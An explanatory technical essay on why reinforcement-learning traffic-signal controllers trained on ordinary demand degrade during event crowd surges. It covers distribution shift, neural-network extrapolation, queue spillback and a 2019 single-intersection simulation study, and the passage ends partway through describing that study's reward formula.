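# Why traffic-signal controllers trained by reinforcement learning on ordinary demand fail under event surges

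## Traffic signals, learned controllers and event crowds

Traffic-signal control is the task of deciding which streams of vehicles at a junction get a green light, and for how long. Most signals use preset timings or simple rules. Over roughly the past decade, researchers have also trained controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out signal changes in a traffic simulator, receives a score based on the queues or delays that follow, and is adjusted until it scores well. Deep reinforcement learning does this by adjusting a neural network. In simulation, these controllers often outperform conventional signals on the traffic they were trained on, but they can do much worse when traffic patterns change, for instance when a concert ends and several thousand drivers leave by the same two roads.

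### What a junction can serve

A *phase* is a set of traffic movements that receive green together, such as the northbound and southbound through lanes. A *cycle* is one full round of the phases, and a phase's *green share* is the fraction of the cycle for which it is green. Hardly anyone crosses for perhaps four seconds at each change of phase, because the junction has to empty before the next phase can begin and drivers take a moment to start moving. Engineers call this *lost time*.

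While a queue discharges on green, cars cross the stop line at a fairly steady rate, called the *saturation flow*. A common rule of thumb is 1,800 vehicles per hour per lane, or one every two seconds. Cars flow at that rate only during green, so a lane's capacity is the saturation flow times the green share. With 30 seconds of usable green in a 90-second cycle, one lane can serve 1,800 × 30/90 = 600 vehicles per hour. If 480 arrive per hour, the *volume-to-capacity ratio* is 480/600, or 0.8. When the ratio is above 1, the queue keeps growing. Delay starts climbing steeply a little below 1, because cars arrive in irregular bunches and any that don't clear on one green add to the queue for the next.

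In a 90-second cycle, four phases with four seconds of lost time each leave 74 seconds of green to share, and every second that one approach gains is taken from another. Frequent switching leaves a smaller share of the time for green, because the same 16 lost seconds take up more than a third of a 45-second cycle. If the approaches together need more green than there is, no controller can stop the queues from growing, and it can only affect where they grow and who waits longest.

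### How conventional signals decide

*Fixed-time control* repeats a preset timing plan whatever the traffic. Engineers draw up the plan from past traffic counts, usually with separate versions for different hours and days, so an evening-peak plan relies on tonight's traffic being similar to that of previous evenings.

*Actuated control* uses vehicle detectors and simple rules to set the length of each green. A green typically continues while cars keep coming, up to a maximum, and ends early when they stop coming. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the prevailing practice in the field, and criticizes many papers on learned controllers for comparing them only with fixed-time signals, which are easier to beat.

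*Adaptive control* adjusts signal timings as traffic changes. The two best-known systems, SCOOT from Britain and SCATS from Sydney, use detector data and traffic-flow models to set the cycle length, how green time is divided, and the offsets between neighbouring signals. An offset is the delay between one signal turning green and the next.

*Max-pressure* is a rule that gives the green light to the phase with the largest difference between upstream and downstream queues. A movement with 12 cars waiting and 9 on the road beyond has a pressure of 3, while one with 8 waiting and an empty road beyond has a pressure of 8, so the second gets the green light. The rule needs no forecast or training.

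That independence is a disadvantage on ordinary days. Taschin, Lazraq and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* that rules like max-pressure outperform preset timings but cannot exploit a junction's regular patterns. If the eastbound queue always builds at 7:50, a max-pressure signal reacts only once the cars are there, while a learned controller can act earlier. Much of the learned controller's advantage comes from such regularities.

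### Signal control as a learning problem

At each decision point, a reinforcement learning controller at a junction receives a *state*, a list of numbers describing the traffic. It chooses a signal phase as its *action* and then gets a *reward*. The *policy* is the learned mapping from states to actions.

*Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (Rodrigues and Azevedo, 2019) uses a fairly typical design. For each phase, the state includes the longest queue on any of its lanes and the time since it last had green. The elapsed times are included partly to keep the controller from neglecting a phase while another has long queues. Every ten seconds the controller picks the next phase, with a three-second yellow if the phase changes. The reward compares the squared queue lengths with those one step earlier and is meant to be high when they fall. (The printed formula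 has the opposite sign, which would reward growing queues, but this is presumably a mistake.) Squaring makes a queue of 20 count four times as much as a queue of 10.

Kwesiga and colleagues use a somewhat different state, action and reward. The state is the number of vehicles in every lane and how long the current green has lasted. The action is one of eight permitted combinations of movements, and the software blocks any choice that would cut short a minimum green or a clearance interval. The reward is the negative of the total delay of all vehicles on the approaches.

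Neither state includes a clock, an event calendar or a count of cars still in the car parks. Any allowance the controller makes for traffic in the next ten minutes has to come from the current queues and what it learned in training.

A good action now may pay off only later, so the controller does not maximise the immediate reward. It maximises the expected discounted return, which adds up all future rewards and counts distant ones for less:

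$$R_t = \sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Kwesiga and colleagues set it at 0.99, so a reward a hundred decisions ahead still counts for about 37 percent of an immediate one. The sum therefore depends heavily on future rewards, which at a junction depend mostly on who arrives next.

In Rodrigues and Azevedo's experiments, controllers train on simulated episodes of four hours of traffic, with ordinary demand taken from detector counts at a real junction between 7 and 11 a.m. on an undisrupted weekday. They ran each experiment for up to 80 episodes and repeated it ten times, because both the simulated traffic and the learning involve chance, so two runs with the same setup can produce different policies.

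Their learning method was deep Q-learning. A *Q-value* is the learned estimate of total future reward after taking a given action in a given state, and the value that the network tries to approximate is

$$Q^*(s,a) = \max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\,\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k \;\middle|\; s_t = s,\; a_t = a\right]$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the best possible policy $\pi$ from then on, averaged over everything that might happen. The network outputs this value for each phase, and the signal gives green to the phase with the highest value. If the values are −40 for north–south and −55 for east–west, north–south gets the green. After each step, training moves the estimate slightly towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state $s'$. The estimates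 therefore depend on which transitions the simulator produced.

Kwesiga and colleagues used proximal policy optimization, or PPO, which trains two networks. The actor outputs a probability for each action, and the critic estimates how good the current state is. When an action turns out better than the critic's estimate, training raises its probability; when it turns out worse, training lowers it. PPO limits how far any one update can profitably go. It takes the ratio $\rho$ of the action's new probability to its old one and the advantage $A$ (how much better than expected the action did), and maximises

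$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big)$$

With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, as in the study, the objective stops increasing once a good action becomes 20 percent more likely than before. This keeps training stable, but it does not affect whether the finished policy can handle traffic that was not in its training.

### When the traffic stops resembling the training data

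Kwesiga and colleagues note that many studies test a controller on the same demand it was trained on. A good result in such a test doesn't show how the controller will perform under *distribution shift*, a difference between the traffic in training and the traffic in use. Taschin and colleagues call this shift a main obstacle to using learned controllers on real streets. Their examples include a major concert and a controller trained where most traffic runs north–south but used where the busiest direction is east–west.

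Let $X$ be the input, such as queue lengths, and $Y$ the output, such as which approach to serve. Shift means that the joint distribution $P(X,Y)$ differs between training and use. It can differ in two ways that matter a great deal for signals.

In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, changes, but the right response to any given input, $P(Y|X)$, does not. Suppose the queue on one approach never passed 15 cars in training and now stands at 60. A sensible response to 60 cars still exists, but the network has had no examples of such a state, so its output is an extrapolation that may be good or terrible. Taschin and colleagues regard this as a shortage of data, to be fixed where possible by adding more.

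In *concept shift*, the inputs look familiar but $P(Y|X)$, the distribution of outcomes given an input, has changed. Suppose ten cars are waiting on the road from the stadium. On every evening in the training data, a queue of ten cleared in a single green and few cars followed, so the controller could safely serve the cross street first. Tonight a match has just ended, and the ten cars are the first of two thousand. The controller receives the same state as it did in training, but the next quarter of an hour will be nothing like what followed then.

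The vocabulary comes from supervised learning, where each example has a correct label. It fits signal control somewhat loosely, because no one gives the controller the correct action for each queue. Transition probabilities describe the problem more exactly. A Q-value depends on $P(s'|s,a)$, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and Taschin and colleagues observe that this probability depends heavily on the future arrival rate. When the arrival rate changes for reasons outside the state, the optimal Q-values also change, and the learned ones are out of date.

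Adding training data helps less here than it does with covariate shift. If the training data includes both ordinary evenings and match nights, and both produce the same ten-car state, the network must output the same compromise between the two futures in both cases, unless the state includes something that distinguishes them.

### How event crowds travel

How much an event shifts demand depends on how tightly its arrivals and departures are bunched. *Managing Travel for Planned Special Events*, a handbook from the US Federal Highway Administration, treats games and concerts at permanent venues as a separate category. Arrivals bunch up because people are anxious to arrive by the start and reserved seats give them no reason to come early. The arrival peak is lower but still pronounced where fans hold general-admission tickets or like to tailgate (picnic by their cars beforehand). Departures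 bunch up because the event ends abruptly. Fairs and conventions mostly lack these peaks, according to the handbook, because people come and go all day. The agency reports that three venues host 75 percent of Detroit's planned special events, so the same few junctions repeatedly get the same sort of surge.

At one regular-season game at the Intuit Dome, a basketball arena near Los Angeles, departures were more concentrated than arrivals. In the hour before the start, 63 percent of arriving traffic came, while 80 percent of departing traffic left in the hour after the end. These figures come from *In Practice*, an account by the consultancy Fehr & Peers of its own monitoring.

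Kyle Field, the Texas A&M University football stadium in College Station, has a much fuller record. It draws around 100,000 people to a modest-sized metropolitan area without freeways, and the university's transportation institute tracks the percentage of roads congested throughout each game day. Congestion before a game tends to last a long time but stay fairly low. Before the Alabama game in October 2023, which drew 108,101 people, the Texas A&M Transportation Institute (2024) recorded more than 5 percent of roads congested from four hours before kick-off until about 30 minutes before. *2025 Kyle Field Transportation Plan Update* (Albert, 2025) puts the pregame peak for the Texas game of November 2024 at 17 percent, four hours before kick-off.

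Congestion builds faster after a game than before it. According to the *2024 Texas A&M Football Transportation Plan Look Ahead Report* (Albert, Lomax and Gupta, 2025), postgame congestion at most games since 2014 does not start to rise until the game is over, then climbs fast, peaks and drops. The Alabama game was unusually bad, with 20 to 25 percent of roads congested for about an hour. So much of the traffic is outbound that the signals on one road out of the area give outbound cars about 85 percent of the green time.

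The score of a game affects how quickly the crowd leaves. When Texas A&M led New Mexico 42–10 after three quarters, fans began to leave, and campus traffic was clear 53 minutes after the final whistle. The Alabama game stayed close, few people left early, and the last areas took about an hour and 45 minutes to clear. That game also drew some 10,000 more people and ended just before six in the evening, so the crowd mixed with ordinary traffic. One stadium can produce quite different surges within a season, and nobody can know on the morning of a game which kind to expect. Even the slower surge lasted less than half as long as a four-hour training episode, which leaves a controller very little time to relearn anything while the crowd is leaving.

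These percentages measure the congestion that remained after police officers, extra outbound lanes and special signal timings had eased it, so they must understate how hard the underlying demand was on the signals. Before the city could retime its signals on game days, some key junctions ran their normal evening-peak plan, which the Texas A&M Transportation Institute (2019) judged insufficient for very large games.

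Counts at a single junction are closer to what a signal controller receives. Fleischer, Pallack and colleagues (2024), in *Video-based Pedestrian and Vehicle Traffic Analysis During Football Games*, filmed a signalised junction about 3,000 feet from the University of Florida's stadium, which holds around 90,000. On big game days, individual movements reached about 900 vehicles an hour and stayed there for hours. Ordinary weekend days seldom reached that level and never stayed there for long. Pedestrians, who also need green time, peaked near 1,000 an hour, against 400 to 500 on other days. Vehicle volume also jumped right after games that ended late in the day. The two night games had the heaviest traffic beforehand, but the cameras had stopped recording by the time the crowd came out, so the data lack the sharpest part of the surge.

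Tian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Urban Traffic Dynamics at High Spatiotemporal Resolution Using Distributed Acoustic Sensing*, cite earlier work that puts the increase in traffic volume at planned events between 10 and 50 percent. They used a buried fibre-optic cable in College Station as a 23-kilometre line of vibration sensors, and on home-game days they found several separate surges, tied to arrivals and departures and concentrated on particular stretches of road. Simulated events tend to increase traffic by more than 50 percent. Rodrigues and Azevedo, for example, represent a coming event by doubling the traffic towards it for two hours. Doubling would be extreme for a whole road network but is believable for one approach beside the car parks, since nearly all the extra cars are going the same way.

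## How a demand surge defeats a policy learned on ordinary traffic

### One lane and one surge hour

In an invented example, one lane at a junction leads away from a stadium car park. The lane has a saturation flow of 1,800 vehicles per hour and a green share of 0.30, so it can serve 540 vehicles per hour. On an ordinary evening, 400 vehicles arrive per hour, giving a volume-to-capacity ratio of 0.74. When a match ends, vehicles arrive at 1,000 per hour for exactly one hour, then at 400 per hour again.

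Suppose the signal keeps its usual split. The queue grows by 1,000 − 540 = 460 vehicles during the hour. Afterwards the lane has only 540 − 400 = 140 vehicles per hour to spare, so the queue needs 460/140, or about 3.3 hours, to clear. Plotted against time, the queue forms a triangle, and the area of the triangle is the total delay:

$$\tfrac12 \times 460 \times \left(1 + \tfrac{460}{140}\right) \approx 986 \text{ vehicle-hours}$$

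The driver who joins at the end of the surge hour waits about 51 minutes.

A better policy could avoid more of that delay when the junction's other phases need less green time. Suppose lost time takes 0.10 of the cycle. If the other phases need only 0.28, the stadium lane can be green for 0.60 of the cycle, which serves 1,080 vehicles per hour and prevents a standing queue. If they need 0.45, the lane can be green for at most 0.45, which serves 810 vehicles per hour and leaves 190 queued at the end of the hour. The queue takes another 28 minutes to clear, and the total delay is about 139 vehicle-hours.

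The rise in delay on a match night is therefore a poor measure of the delay caused by distribution shift. At the busier version of the junction, 139 of the 986 vehicle-hours come from the crowd itself and the other 847 from the policy. To separate the two, an experiment needs a *surge-trained reference*, a controller trained on the surge itself. The delay caused by the shift is the difference in delay between the controller trained on ordinary traffic and this reference on the same surge.

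The fixed split represents a policy that fails to respond, but a controller that receives queue lengths would be unlikely to hold its split for an hour while 460 cars pile up. We still need to explain why a learned policy that receives them would respond too little, too late or in the wrong direction.

### Queues longer than any in training

Many neural networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Rodrigues and Azevedo's signal controller has two hidden layers of them. Such a network computes a function made of flat pieces. Within the range of the training data, the slope can change from piece to piece to follow the data, but outside it the last piece continues. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that the output of a two-layer ReLU network quickly approaches a straight line along any direction away from the origin.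 In the paper's experiments, the output began to straighten almost at the edge of the training data.

Suppose a network has learned to output the square of a queue's length from examples with 0 to 15 cars. At 15 cars, the square is 225 and rising by about 30 per car. If the network continues in a straight line from there, it outputs 1,575 for a queue of 60 cars, while the correct value is 3,600.

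Squares matter here because Rodrigues and Azevedo reward changes in squared queue lengths. An error of that size need not lead to a bad decision, though. The signal only compares phases with each other, and the comparison can be much simpler than the values. If a green lets $d$ cars out of a queue of $q$, the square falls by $q^2-(q-d)^2 = 2dq-d^2$. The immediate advantage of serving a queue of $q$ over a queue of $p$ is then

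$$(2dq-d^2)-(2dp-d^2) = 2d\,(q-p)$$

which is a straight line in the queue lengths. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* found that ReLU networks extrapolate linear functions well, so a controller might go on ranking the phases correctly far beyond its training range.

*Exactness at Inference* (2026) restates this result on the condition that the training data are diverse enough. Ordinary traffic may not be. If two approaches always fill up together in the morning peak, the network can learn little about what each queue contributes separately, and a stadium crowd lengthens only one of them. The later effects of a green light, including how long the queue will last and whether it will block another road, are also not linear. How well the network extrapolates therefore depends on slopes that the training data barely determine.

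PPO controllers have a related weakness. The actor network scores each phase and converts the scores into probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum. If the scores keep moving apart linearly, the probability of one phase approaches 1. *Exactness at Inference* cites a proof that ReLU networks make arbitrarily confident predictions far from their training data. A controller could therefore be most confident in traffic least like the traffic it was trained on. The theory is less certain for smoother activation functions. The shape of a single GELU, a common smooth alternative, suggests that a network of them would flatten out on one side, but the one the study measured diverged on both.

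A controller that stores its Q-values in a table can detect a new state because the table has no entry for it. *Traffic Co-Simulation Framework Empowered by Infrastructure Camera Sensing and Reinforcement Learning* (Azfar, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses such a controller. If the current state has no entry, the controller takes no action, and the software forces a change when a phase has been stuck for more than 60 seconds. This is crude, but a deep controller has no check for new states unless someone adds one. It outputs four Q-values in the same form whether the queue has 6 cars or 60.

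Researchers have both proved and measured the straight-line behaviour, but its role in a failing traffic signal is an inference, because Rodrigues and Azevedo report travel times during their surge and not the Q-values behind each decision.

### Ordinary arrival rates inside the Q-values

A policy can also make poor decisions on queues well within the range covered in training, because of the outdated Q-values that Taschin and colleagues describe.

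On an ordinary evening, a signal with 140 vehicles per hour of spare capacity clears a queue of ten cars in 10/140 of an hour, or 4.3 minutes. Letting one more car through now keeps the queue one car shorter for all of that time, which saves 4.3 vehicle-minutes of delay.

Now take the same ten cars with half an hour of the surge still to come. Under the usual split the queue grows to 240 and needs another 1.7 hours to clear. Letting one more car through now shortens the queue by one car for 2.2 hours, which is 31 times the ordinary saving. A policy that still works with the ordinary figure gives the green to the cross street whenever that saves more than about four minutes. (The factor of 31 assumes that the split never improves. A policy that adapts would clear the queue sooner, and the factor would be smaller.)

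Even the ordinary figure rises as the queue grows, reaching 26 minutes at 60 cars, so a policy with outdated values still reacts if it extrapolates sensibly. But it reacts only after the cars have arrived, and loses the advantage of acting early that made it better than a simple rule on ordinary days. Max-pressure has no stored values that could go out of date.

Researchers have studied bad value estimates most closely in offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns from a fixed log of past decisions. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) calls the problem *extrapolation error* and notes that the estimate for a state and action can be arbitrarily bad if the log holds too little data near them. Q-learning worsens the errors because its training target uses the highest Q-value in the next state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this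 maximum tends to select whichever action the network overestimates, and that the error spreads backwards into the estimates for earlier states.

A signal controller trained in a simulator tries out its own choices, so when it overestimates the value of a phase, it soon receives a lower reward than predicted and the estimate comes down. This correction works only for states that occur in training. Once training stops and a surge begins, errors no longer spread from one estimate to another, but the controller still gives green to the phase with the highest estimated value. When the estimates for all four phases are unreliable, the highest is often the one with the largest upward error, and nothing corrects it.

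The correct Q-values depend on arrival rates by definition, but it is hard to tell how much of the delay in a surge comes from outdated values. A surge brings new queue lengths and new arrival rates at the same time, so a simple before-and-after test cannot separate the effect of outdated values from that of poor extrapolation.

### Inputs that stop rising

Limiting a network's inputs can keep it from extrapolating, and sensors often limit them anyway. Azfar and colleagues, for example, use cameras on the signal poles and count only the vehicles within a central rectangle of each image.

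Pei, Borger and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control*, scale one of their queue inputs so that ten vehicles equals 1. If the input is capped at 1, the network receives the same value for queues of 10 and 60. If it isn't capped, a queue of 60 gives an input of 6, and the network again has to extrapolate.

When an input has reached its limit, the controller cannot distinguish an approach with 15 cars from one with 200. It also gets no sign of progress, since a green that lets 20 cars out of a queue of 200 leaves the reading at full. If a full reading meant about a dozen cars throughout training, the policy has learned to treat it as a queue that one or two greens will clear, even though the queue in a surge may be far longer.

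A gentler option is to compress the numbers. *Learning to Stabilize Online Reinforcement Learning in Unbounded State Spaces* (Pavse, Zurek and colleagues, 2023) tests several formulas for this on simulated queues. A logarithm turns queues of 10 and 100 into 2.4 and 4.6, which are closer together but still easy to distinguish. A sigmoid turns them into 0.99995 and a number indistinguishable from 1. According to the paper, the sigmoid removes the need to extrapolate but may make all large queues look alike, while the logarithm still requires some extrapolation.

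Compression improved performance considerably when combined with an extra penalty for growing queues. Without the penalty, no form of compression, including the sigmoid, stabilised the queues, so extrapolation from large inputs cannot have been the only problem. However, these experiments tested controllers that were still learning, so the effect of capped inputs on a fully trained signal policy during a surge remains an inference.

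### Bad choices and still stranger queues

Unlike errors in most applications of machine learning, a signal controller's mistake affects the next decision it has to make, because the cars it fails to serve are still there ten seconds later.

Wigmore, Shrader and Modiano (2024), in *Intervention-Assisted Policy Gradient Methods for Online Stochastic Queuing Network Optimization*, describe an *extrapolation loop*. The controller meets a queue state outside its experience and, because neural networks extrapolate badly, chooses a poor action. The queues then grow into even less familiar states, where its next choice is likely to be poor too. Wigmore and colleagues describe this loop for controllers that learn on a live network. Simulated training interrupts it by periodically resetting the queues, which is impossible on a real street. A policy that no longer learns can enter the same loop and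 cannot learn to correct its choices.

Pavse and colleagues studied runaway queues in a very simple system. One server chooses between two queues, which together need about 79 percent of its time, so it has capacity to spare. The only serious mistake is to serve an empty queue while jobs wait in the other. An agent trained with a standard form of PPO did this in about 40 percent of its actions, and its queues kept growing. With the extra penalty for growing queues, the agent soon stopped doing this, and after 100,000 steps it had 20 or fewer jobs waiting 95 percent of the time.

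One proposed explanation for the instability of learned queueing policies is poor credit assignment, meaning that the agent cannot tell which actions helped. If it serves a queue just as a new job arrives, the queue is no shorter and a good action looks useless. *Differentiable Discrete Event Simulation for Queuing Network Control* (2024) looks for a source of such instability in how the policy turns scores into choices. The usual softmax gives every option a probability above zero, so even an empty queue gets some service.

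Pavse and colleagues' method also worked on simulated traffic signals, while existing methods failed. The simulator limits each lane to about 100 cars, so the loop evidently doesn't need infinite queues. But their agents started from random behaviour and learned as they went. The experiments therefore show that queues can grow out of control while a controller is still learning, even when it has capacity to spare, but not that a well-trained controller will lose control of them after a match.

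A better reward may not solve the problem. The penalty that worked so well in the two-queue system, the change in squared queue lengths, is nearly the whole reward in Rodrigues and Azevedo's design. Their controller still did badly in a surge when it had trained only on ordinary demand.

A policy trained on ordinary traffic may keep failing after a surge ends because of the queue left behind. Wigmore and colleagues call a policy strongly stable if the long-run average queue stays finite from *any* starting point. After the surge hour, the stadium lane is back to 400 arrivals per hour, as in training, but 460 cars are already waiting. A policy that handles ordinary demand well from an empty road may not handle it with that queue. Wigmore and colleagues therefore let a simple rule with proven stability take over whenever the total queue passes a threshold. This rule's stability guarantee applies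 to networks that some policy can stabilise, so it does not prevent a queue from growing while demand exceeds capacity.

### When the queue reaches the next junction

At seven metres per car, a single-lane queue of 460 cars is 3.2 kilometres long. If the next junction upstream is 300 metres away, about 43 cars fill the space, which takes less than six minutes in the stadium example. In Azfar and colleagues' simulated downtown, some signals are only 40 to 50 metres apart, with room for about six or seven cars between them.

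Engineers call this *spillback*. In *Link-Based Multimodal Traffic Dynamics Model in Continuous-Time Framework* (2026), cars that cannot enter a full road stay in the upstream junction and block conflicting traffic until they leave. Cross-street traffic then cannot move even when its light is green. Until this point the surge had only raised demand, but spillback also lowers capacity, including for drivers whose routes don't go near the stadium.

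The upstream controller also faces its own distribution shift. On ordinary evenings, a green for the cross street shortened the queue there, but during the surge the same green in the same state has no effect. *Toward Dependency Dynamics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2025) explains, in terms of Q-learning, that spillback at one junction changes the state transitions at its neighbour, and therefore the neighbour's optimal Q-values.

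A surge may also change the best strategy. According to *A Taxonomy of Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2023), most adaptive methods and most conventional timing plans assume that each junction has enough capacity. When a junction doesn't have enough, coordination serves mainly to avoid gridlock and let as much traffic through as possible. SCOOT, for example, can hold cars back at selected places, a measure called gating. Training on ordinary demand is unlikely to teach a policy to use gating, because holding cars back in ordinary traffic only adds delay.

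Rodrigues and Azevedo simulated a single junction with no neighbours, so their results leave out spillback and may understate the damage in a real street network. However, *Congested Urban Networks Tend to Be Insensitive to Signal Settings* (2020) finds that signal settings make little difference once a network is congested. If so, a surge-trained controller would do hardly better than an ordinary one after the network fills up, and most of the avoidable loss would occur in the minutes before that. The paper assumes that drivers adapt to the congestion, which is a strong assumption for a crowd with only two roads out.

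### Rare hours in an average

All of this could matter less if training included surges. In a faithful sample of a year's traffic, there would not be many. Forty surge hours out of 8,760 are 0.46 percent of experience. Since training maximises average return, what it optimises is

$$J = 0.9954\, J_{\text{ordinary}} + 0.0046\, J_{\text{surge}}$$

where each $J$ is the average return per hour of that kind. An ordinary hour counts for about as much as any other hour, but there are 218 of them for each surge hour. A change that saves 200 vehicle-hours in every surge hour and costs one vehicle-hour in every ordinary hour makes the average worse, so training would reject it.

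Surges are rare but cause very large delays, which weakens this rarity argument. In the busier version of the stadium junction, the best response saves 847 vehicle-hours, easily enough to outweigh a loss of one or even three vehicle-hours in each ordinary hour. A training process that truly maximised the average would learn to handle a surge that bad. The greater difficulty is that the process must discover the right response from very few examples. Rodrigues and Azevedo's method learns from a memory of the latest 10,000 observations. If these were a random sample from the year, about 46 would come from surge hours, spread over every stage of the queue's growth and decline.

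A good policy makes long queues even rarer. *RL-QN* (2020), a method for controlling queues, learns a policy only for backlogs below a threshold and applies a simple rule above it, because a stable system seldom has a large backlog. Most signal controllers use their learned policy at every backlog. Long queues probably do occur early in their training, when the policy is still poor. But at one decision every ten seconds, a four-hour episode has 1,440 decisions, so the replay memory in Rodrigues and Azevedo's controller holds roughly the last seven episodes. In a run of 80 episodes, those early queues would have dropped out of memory well before training ended.

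Training often includes no surges at all. Pei and colleagues train their baseline controller on a single pattern, in which 400 vehicles per hour enter at each of twelve edges of the network. They distinguish its average return over a set of scenarios from its return in the worst one, and point out that a standard objective guarantees nothing about the worst. *Efficiency and Equity are Both Essential* (2020) criticises earlier work for training on a single one-hour episode or on fewer than 3,000 vehicles per hour, which is about where the paper's own four-way junction starts to saturate. Its controller trained on total flows from 0 to 6,000 vehicles per hour. *A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control* (2026) observes that robust methods for traffic signals have mostly dealt with sensor noise and disturbed inputs rather than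 changes in demand.

A controller seems to need long queues in its training data, whether or not they come from event days. In *Systematic Analyses of Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Signalized Urban Corridors*, Song, Eder and colleagues (2026) trained controllers at a single demand level, close to the most that max-pressure could serve. They mapped each controller's *capacity region*, the set of demand combinations under which its queues remain stable. The learned controllers had substantially larger regions than max-pressure. Training near capacity produces long queues by chance even without a surge, which may be why these controllers coped so well, but the study didn't compare them with controllers trained on light traffic. It also tested steady demand rather than a sudden wave.

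Too much congestion during training can hinder learning, however. *Large-scale traffic signal control using machine learning* (2019) held the density of vehicles in a simulated network constant during training. At a density of 0.85 (where 1 presumably means a full network), the controller never learned a sensible policy. At 0.5 and above, training made an already good policy worse. The paper's conjecture is that the congestion is responsible, rather than the learning algorithm. When every road is full, good and bad choices have much the same result, so the rewards provide little to learn from. A training surge may need to be severe enough to produce long queues but mild enough that the signals still affect traffic.

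### From small differences to extreme runs

On ordinary traffic, the differences between policies from separate training runs are hard to notice. The table uses the stadium lane again, this time with five hypothetical runs whose policies learned different green shares and hold them all evening.

| Green share | Vehicles served per hour | Queue after the surge hour | Further time to clear | Total delay (vehicle-hours) |
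|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1,080 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 0.50 | 900 | 100 | 12 minutes | 60 |
| 0.40 | 720 | 280 | 53 minutes | 263 |
| 0.30 | 540 | 460 | 3.3 hours | 986 |
| 0.25 | 450 | 550 | 11 hours | 3,300 |

These figures count only the standing queue, not the ordinary wait at a red light. All five shares can serve the usual 400 vehicles per hour. On the surge night, cutting the share from 0.50 to 0.40 adds about 200 vehicle-hours, while cutting it from 0.30 to 0.25, half as large a step, adds more than 2,300. A smaller share leaves a longer queue and less spare capacity to clear it, and the two effects multiply. The mean of the five runs is 922 vehicle-hours, well above the median of 263, because one run accounts for most of the total.

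A real policy changes its split as the queue grows, which can correct an error or amplify it. Suppose that in three training runs, the cross street's Q-value is 20 points higher than the stadium approach's when 15 cars are waiting on the stadium approach, the longest queue there in training. In the first run, each additional stadium car reduces that lead by 1 point, so the stadium approach gets its green at 35 cars. In the second, each car reduces it by only 0.2 points, and the green comes at 115 cars. In the third, the lead grows slightly with every car, so the policy favors the cross street more as the stadium queue gets longer. The three policies choose the same action in every state in the training data and differ only in how the lead changes at longer queues, which training never tested.

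The third run is the dangerous one because its error is self-reinforcing. In the other two, a longer queue eventually brings more green, which limits the damage. Rodrigues and Azevedo include the time since each phase last had green in the state, which offers some protection against the third case, but in a long surge that input can also leave its training range. Spillback can then make a bad run far worse, because a queue that had stopped just short of the next junction can block a second road if it grows by five cars.

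Rodrigues and Azevedo's surge test fits this account, since the controller without surge experience had worse travel times on average and unstable results, some of them extremely poor. The test does not show which mechanism was responsible. To find out, an experimenter would have to change one thing at a time, for instance by starting a trained policy with a long queue under ordinary arrivals, and then with a short queue under surge arrivals. Extrapolation would be the more likely cause if only the long queue led to poor control, and outdated Q-values would be more likely if control worsened under surge arrivals while queues were still short.

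## The 2019 concert-and-match experiment at one intersection

Rodrigues and Azevedo, of the MLSM research group at the Technical University of Denmark, presented an early surge test at a conference in Auckland in October 2019. They used a single intersection, which looks modest by later standards, but they compared two controllers under the same surge, one trained only on ordinary traffic and the other trained on the surge. Few other studies make this comparison.

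### One junction, two surges

The junction has four approaches with four lanes each, and each lane serves a single movement. AIMSUN, a commercial simulator that models every driver's braking and acceleration, simulates the traffic. The base demand comes from the weekday-morning detector counts. An imaginary venue lies just north of the junction.

In the "before event" scenario, all traffic heading north doubles during the second and third hours of the four-hour episode. In the "after event" scenario, traffic arriving from the north rises to 2.5 times its usual level for two hours in the middle, whatever its destination. (Few matches end at nine in the morning, so this crowd mixes with commuters it would rarely meet.)

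The paper gives no units for the base demand, but the counts come in half-hour periods, so the figures are presumably vehicles per half hour. If so, and if the rows of the printed table are origins, demand during the surge hours is as follows.

| Approach | Base | Before event | After event |
|---|---|---|---|
| North (venue side) | 250.6 | 250.6 | 626.5 |
| East | 137.3 | 150.1 | 137.3 |
| Approach 2 | 475.3 | 694.5 | 475.3 |
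| Approach 3 | 308.2 | 460.8 | 308.2 |
| Total | 1,171.4 | 1,556.0 | 1,547.3 |

Both surges add about a third to total traffic. Before the event, the extra cars arrive on three approaches. Afterwards, they all arrive on one, which goes from third busiest to busiest.

Outside the surge, the largest movement from the north averages 154 vehicles per half hour, with 71 in brackets, presumably the standard deviation. If so, none of the eight half-hour counts behind that average can exceed about 342. During the surge the movement averages around 386, so the base-trained controller almost certainly never trained on such a flow. If the movement has one lane with a saturation flow of 1,800 vehicles per hour, the share of green time it needs rises from 17 to 43 percent.

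### What the controller receives and what it learns

For each phase $p$, the controller receives the longest queue on any lane that the phase serves:

$$s_p^t = \max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_p} q_l^t$$

Here $q_l^t$ is the number of vehicles waiting in lane $l$ at time $t$, and $\mathcal{L}_p$ is the set of lanes. Rodrigues and Azevedo chose the maximum because it keeps the state small and reduces the effect of a single broken sensor. In a surge, however, the maximum hides how many cars are waiting in the other lanes. Lanes with 14, 3 and 2 cars give the same input as lanes with 14, 13 and 12, though the second set holds about twice as many cars.

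With the sign corrected, the reward is

$$r^t = \sum_{p} \big(s_p^{t-1}\big)^2 - \sum_{p} \big(s_p^{t}\big)^2$$

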